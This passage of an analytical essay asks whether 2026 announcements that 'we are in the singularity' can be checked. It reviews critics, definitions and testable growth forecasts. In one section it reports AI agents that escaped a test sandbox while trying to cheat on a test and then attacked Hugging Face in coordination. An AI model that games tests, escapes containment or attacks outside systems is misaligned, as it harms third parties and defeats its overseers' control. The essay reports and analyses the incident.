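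"The Gentle Singularity" later says that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that progress follows "one smooth curve", an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly and Seth use the same fact to argue against dating the singularity. A smooth curve could still include a point of no return, as in Bostrom's comparison with a black hole, but someone who says we have passed it should be able to say where it was.

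Altman presents a new growth rate only as a possibility. He writes that if AI lets people do a decade's research in a year or a month, which would be 10 or 120 times faster, the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different". The only present speed-up he mentions is that some scientists say they are two or three times as productive as before.

Altman comes closest to defining the singularity when he says that wonders "become routine, and then table stakes". This is very hard to refute, because people's astonishment at AI can be taken as a sign that wonders are arriving, and a lack of astonishment as a sign that they have become routine. A long period without new wonders would count against it, but Altman doesn't say how long, or what qualifies as a wonder.

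His ordinary forecasts are much better. He expected 2026 to bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and the Riemann proof is a strong candidate for such an insight. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. But AI could produce a new insight whether its abilities were growing exponentially, hyperbolically or ever more slowly, so this success is not evidence of a singularity.

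### Who gains from the announcement

Critics often call these announcements marketing. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of Altman's statements sound more like "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Dengel warns against the "economisation of the singularity" in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, an opinion piece for the German AI research centre DFKI. Even the sympathetic newsletter Faster, Please! calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, though it treats his essay as a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade.

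The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks Altman's essay tries to convince people that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. Both complaints can be right. Altman promises "wildly abundant" intelligence and a 2030s in which people still swim in lakes, so the essay can excite investors and calm everyone else.

Still, nearly everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, has called talk of the singularity "made up", The Week reports, and according to TechCentral.ie he suggested that people who speculate about it often want to seem intellectually superior. In September 2026 he accused the cybersecurity industry of stirring up fear to sell products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, as quoted in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*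 (2026). But frightened governments might restrict AI, which would hurt Nvidia, so Huang also has a commercial reason to dismiss such fears. He uses terms loosely, too. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, notes that he declared AGI achieved in March although nobody agrees on what it means.

Yann LeCun, another critic, is building AI with a different design from today's language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a public bet about what AI will be able to do. In his November post, Musk celebrated a competitor's result, which is unusual for an advertiser, although xAI also gains when investors are enthusiastic about AI in general.

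Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in the same week as the Riemann proof, so it had an obvious reason to want a triumph. But Alpöge had also written the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified that the proof of the classical hypothesis was correct. It is about 17 million lines long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human fully understands it yet, but nobody has to take Anthropic's word that it is correct. When listeners can't check a claim, as with "we are in the singularity", they have to rely on the speaker's judgement, so it is reasonable to give weight to what the speaker stands to gain.

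### Which singularity?

Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, a post of July 2026, says that as far as he knows none of the executives has defined the word. He therefore tries several meanings himself:

- Technology grows beyond human control. Marcus replies that people can still switch AI off, and that the main reason they don't is greed.
- Humans merge with AI through brain–computer interfaces, an idea he takes from an interview with Kurzweil. This plainly hasn't happened.
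- Nobody can see into the future any more. Marcus doesn't think we are there yet.
- A machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, as in Good's definition. Marcus lists ten things that AI as good as the best human experts should be able to do, and counts at most two that it can.

He adds that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly started hiring again.

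His answer about control is weaker than it looks. If greed reliably stops people from switching the machines off, being able to do so may not protect them. The hiring is some evidence that AI can't yet do most jobs, but AI research could speed up inside a few companies long before it affected employment.

The count of two is also from July, and such evidence goes out of date quickly. Live Science reported that the best AI had scored 30.2% that month on the latest ARC-AGI test, which measures how well a system teaches itself new skills. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up. Marcus's list includes a scientific discovery of Nobel quality, and someone could argue that the Riemann proof now qualifies, although a person directed the work. Even if it does, AI is still far from surpassing everyone at everything, so Marcus's conclusion about Good's definition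 still holds.

Marcus calls "singularity" too vague to refute and then refutes it four times, which is somewhat inconsistent. His complaint works better as an objection to switching between meanings. Each definite meaning is false or unproven, but the speaker can always move to another.

Musk, for example, said in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity. That same month, he predicted at Davos that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of the year, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence by end of 2026* (2026). In November, ten months after saying we were already in the singularity, he welcomed people to it. If the singularity requires machines that are smarter than people, then by his own forecast it could not have begun in January. If it only means very rapid change, it could have begun then, but the November announcement of superintelligence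 was about something else.

Crowcroft goes further and accuses the industry of "deliberate confusion" between the singularity, AGI and the uploading of human minds to computers. The confusion is real, but it is hard to show that anyone intends it, since Vinge had no AI company to promote when he mixed two meanings of the term in 1983.

LeCun replied to Musk's November post within hours. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he says that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and Musk has billions of hours of driving data. He adds that no robot comes close to an untrained eight-year-old. One user objected that the 17-year-old also has 17 years of experience of the world. Another said that self-driving cars already carry passengers and drive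 better than humans.

The user is right about the teenager, but LeCun's comparison is still evidence against claims that a machine is better than people at everything. It has much less bearing on whether the growth law has changed. In Good's argument, the feedback comes from machines designing better machines. An AI that could do only that might set off an intelligence explosion even if it couldn't drive.

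Riemer and Peter (2026), of the University of Sydney, argue that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are both climbing, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do. If so, there is no one day on which AI overtakes human intelligence, and the threshold meaning of the singularity is hard to defend. But researchers can still measure how quickly AI improves at a particular task, and whether that improvement is speeding up.

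### A break-in is not an awakening

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. The attack was one of the events Musk was responding to in his July post.

Riemer and Peter think the incident shows a security failure at OpenAI rather than an emerging superintelligence. They say the systems did what people had built them to do, very fast, and sometimes ran "in directions we forgot to fence off". They describe an "anthropomorphic seduction" in which people hear fluent language, imagine a mind behind it, and mistake a security failure for an awakening. Crowcroft says OpenAI hadn't built a proper sandbox. Marcus points out that a person at OpenAI started the exercise, and that the company's ordinary safeguards would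 have prevented the attack.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in the singularity, AI would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The agents were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

These critics are right that the attack is no evidence of an awakening. But the poor sandbox only explains how the agents got out, not how they then attacked another company, or how hundreds of them coordinated the attack, as Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* describes. The chatbots of 2023 would probably have done nothing of the kind in an equally bad sandbox. So the incident is evidence that AI has become more capable, as well as of poor security. We can't tell from it whether the growth law has changed, because one event doesn't give a growth rate.

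### An older complaint

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in favor of more precise terms, such as "intelligence explosion". He wrote that people had used "singularity" in too many senses and that it had picked up utopian, almost religious associations irrelevant to his argument.

By then the word was also a brand. In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which is best known for courses and conferences for business executives and is not an accredited university. In 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its name and annual conference to Singularity University, and then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

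The Australian economist John Quiggin was already sceptical when he reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005. He reposted the review in October 2026 because it covered nearly all the claims he had been reading lately. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) adds the joke that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. The joke is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who has kept his date at 2045 since 2005.

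The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) traces the marketing back to the name of the field. It claims that John McCarthy came up with "artificial intelligence" in 1956 to promote a subject that had failed under the name "automata studies". Even if that is the whole story, the field went on to produce machines that help prove theorems, so the origin of its name is a poor guide to whether the field has substance. The article's better argument is that talk of "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers, draws attention to imagined future dangers and away from the problems AI causes now. That could be true even if superintelligence is coming.

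Some people use "singularity" with care. *Telling the Future* adopts Vinge's sense, in which people would have to discard their old models of the world, and asks whether AI is close to improving itself without supervision. Vinge's definition is clear enough to discuss, but it doesn't specify which models have to fail, or how badly.

A loosely defined term can still refer to something real. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began and ended, but hardly anyone concludes that it didn't happen. That name, however, became common long after the change was under way. Seth thinks people will likewise be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. If he is right, Altman and Musk could turn out to be correct about 2026 without having had good grounds for saying so.

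### How to make an announcement checkable

Someone who wants to announce a singularity in the present tense could still give other people a way to check it. The announcement would need to state:

- the quantity that is growing, and how to measure it
- its growth law before and after the change, with numbers
- the date of the change, or a range of dates
- an observation that would show the claim to be wrong

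Of the items on this list, Altman's podcast remark gives only a date ("this is the moment"). Hassabis's statement gives two numbers and a rough deadline.

"10 times the industrial revolution" could mean several things, but world product is a natural measure for the comparison. By Roodman's estimates, it grew 3.7-fold in the 93 years between 1820 and 1913. At ten times the speed, the same growth would take a little over nine years.

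| Reading | Growth of world product in 9.3 years | Average growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same growth, ten times as fast | 3.7-fold | 15% |
| Ten times the final multiple | 37-fold | 48% |
| Ten times as many doublings | about 530,000-fold | about 310% |

The first reading ignores one of Hassabis's two factors of ten and still implies growth more than four times as fast as the 3.5% a year of the 2010s. The last is absurd, though it is a literal reading of his words.

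On the mildest reading, a checkable version of the claim is that world product, adjusted for inflation, will grow at about 3.5% a year until AGI arrives, which will happen by May 2031, and then at an average of 15% a year for about nine years. By late 2040 it should be at least 3.7 times its 2031 level, compared with about 1.4 times if growth stayed at 3.5%. The claim is wrong if world product has not doubled by then.

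Hassabis might well reject this version. He said only that AGI was possible within five years, not that it would happen, and he may have been thinking of society more than of output, in which case he would have to name a quantity other than output. The version also leaves open whether the new growth is exponential or hyperbolic. The two would be hard to tell apart, because at 15% a year output would double less than twice in nine years.

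Bond markets might give an earlier sign. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow, so both push up interest rates. Fortune (2026) reports the economist Basil Halperin's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real interest rates (rates after inflation). Investors who expected growth of 15% instead of 3.5% should push real rates up by more than 11 points. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to technology companies' huge spending on data centres. So investors don't seem to expect anything like a singularity, though they could be wrong.

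Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, suggests watching whether the elasticity of demand for computing is above or below 1. Elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise for each 1% fall in price. If the price halves, people spend the same amount at an elasticity of 1, 41% more at 1.5, and 29% less at 0.5. For decades the figure has been close to 1, and information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. Quiggin expects AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents become a reality, which would require that share to climb steeply. If AI transforms only a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, he expects investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres. In late November 2026 he thought the second outcome looked a bit more plausible, but added that nobody could be sure.

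Replacing "singularity" with "regime change" would make an announcement more precise only if the forecaster said beforehand which number in the growth law will change and by how much. Growth rates vary all the time, so anyone can otherwise pick out a good or bad stretch and call it a new regime. In Roodman's data, world product grew by 3.0% a year in the 1990s and 3.8% in the 2000s, and without a stated threshold there is no way to decide whether that was a regime change. A more useful forecast would be, for example, that the doubling time of METR's time horizon has fallen from 196 days to 131 and will stay at 131 for two more years. METR could test that, provided it first finds tasks long enough to measure the newest models.
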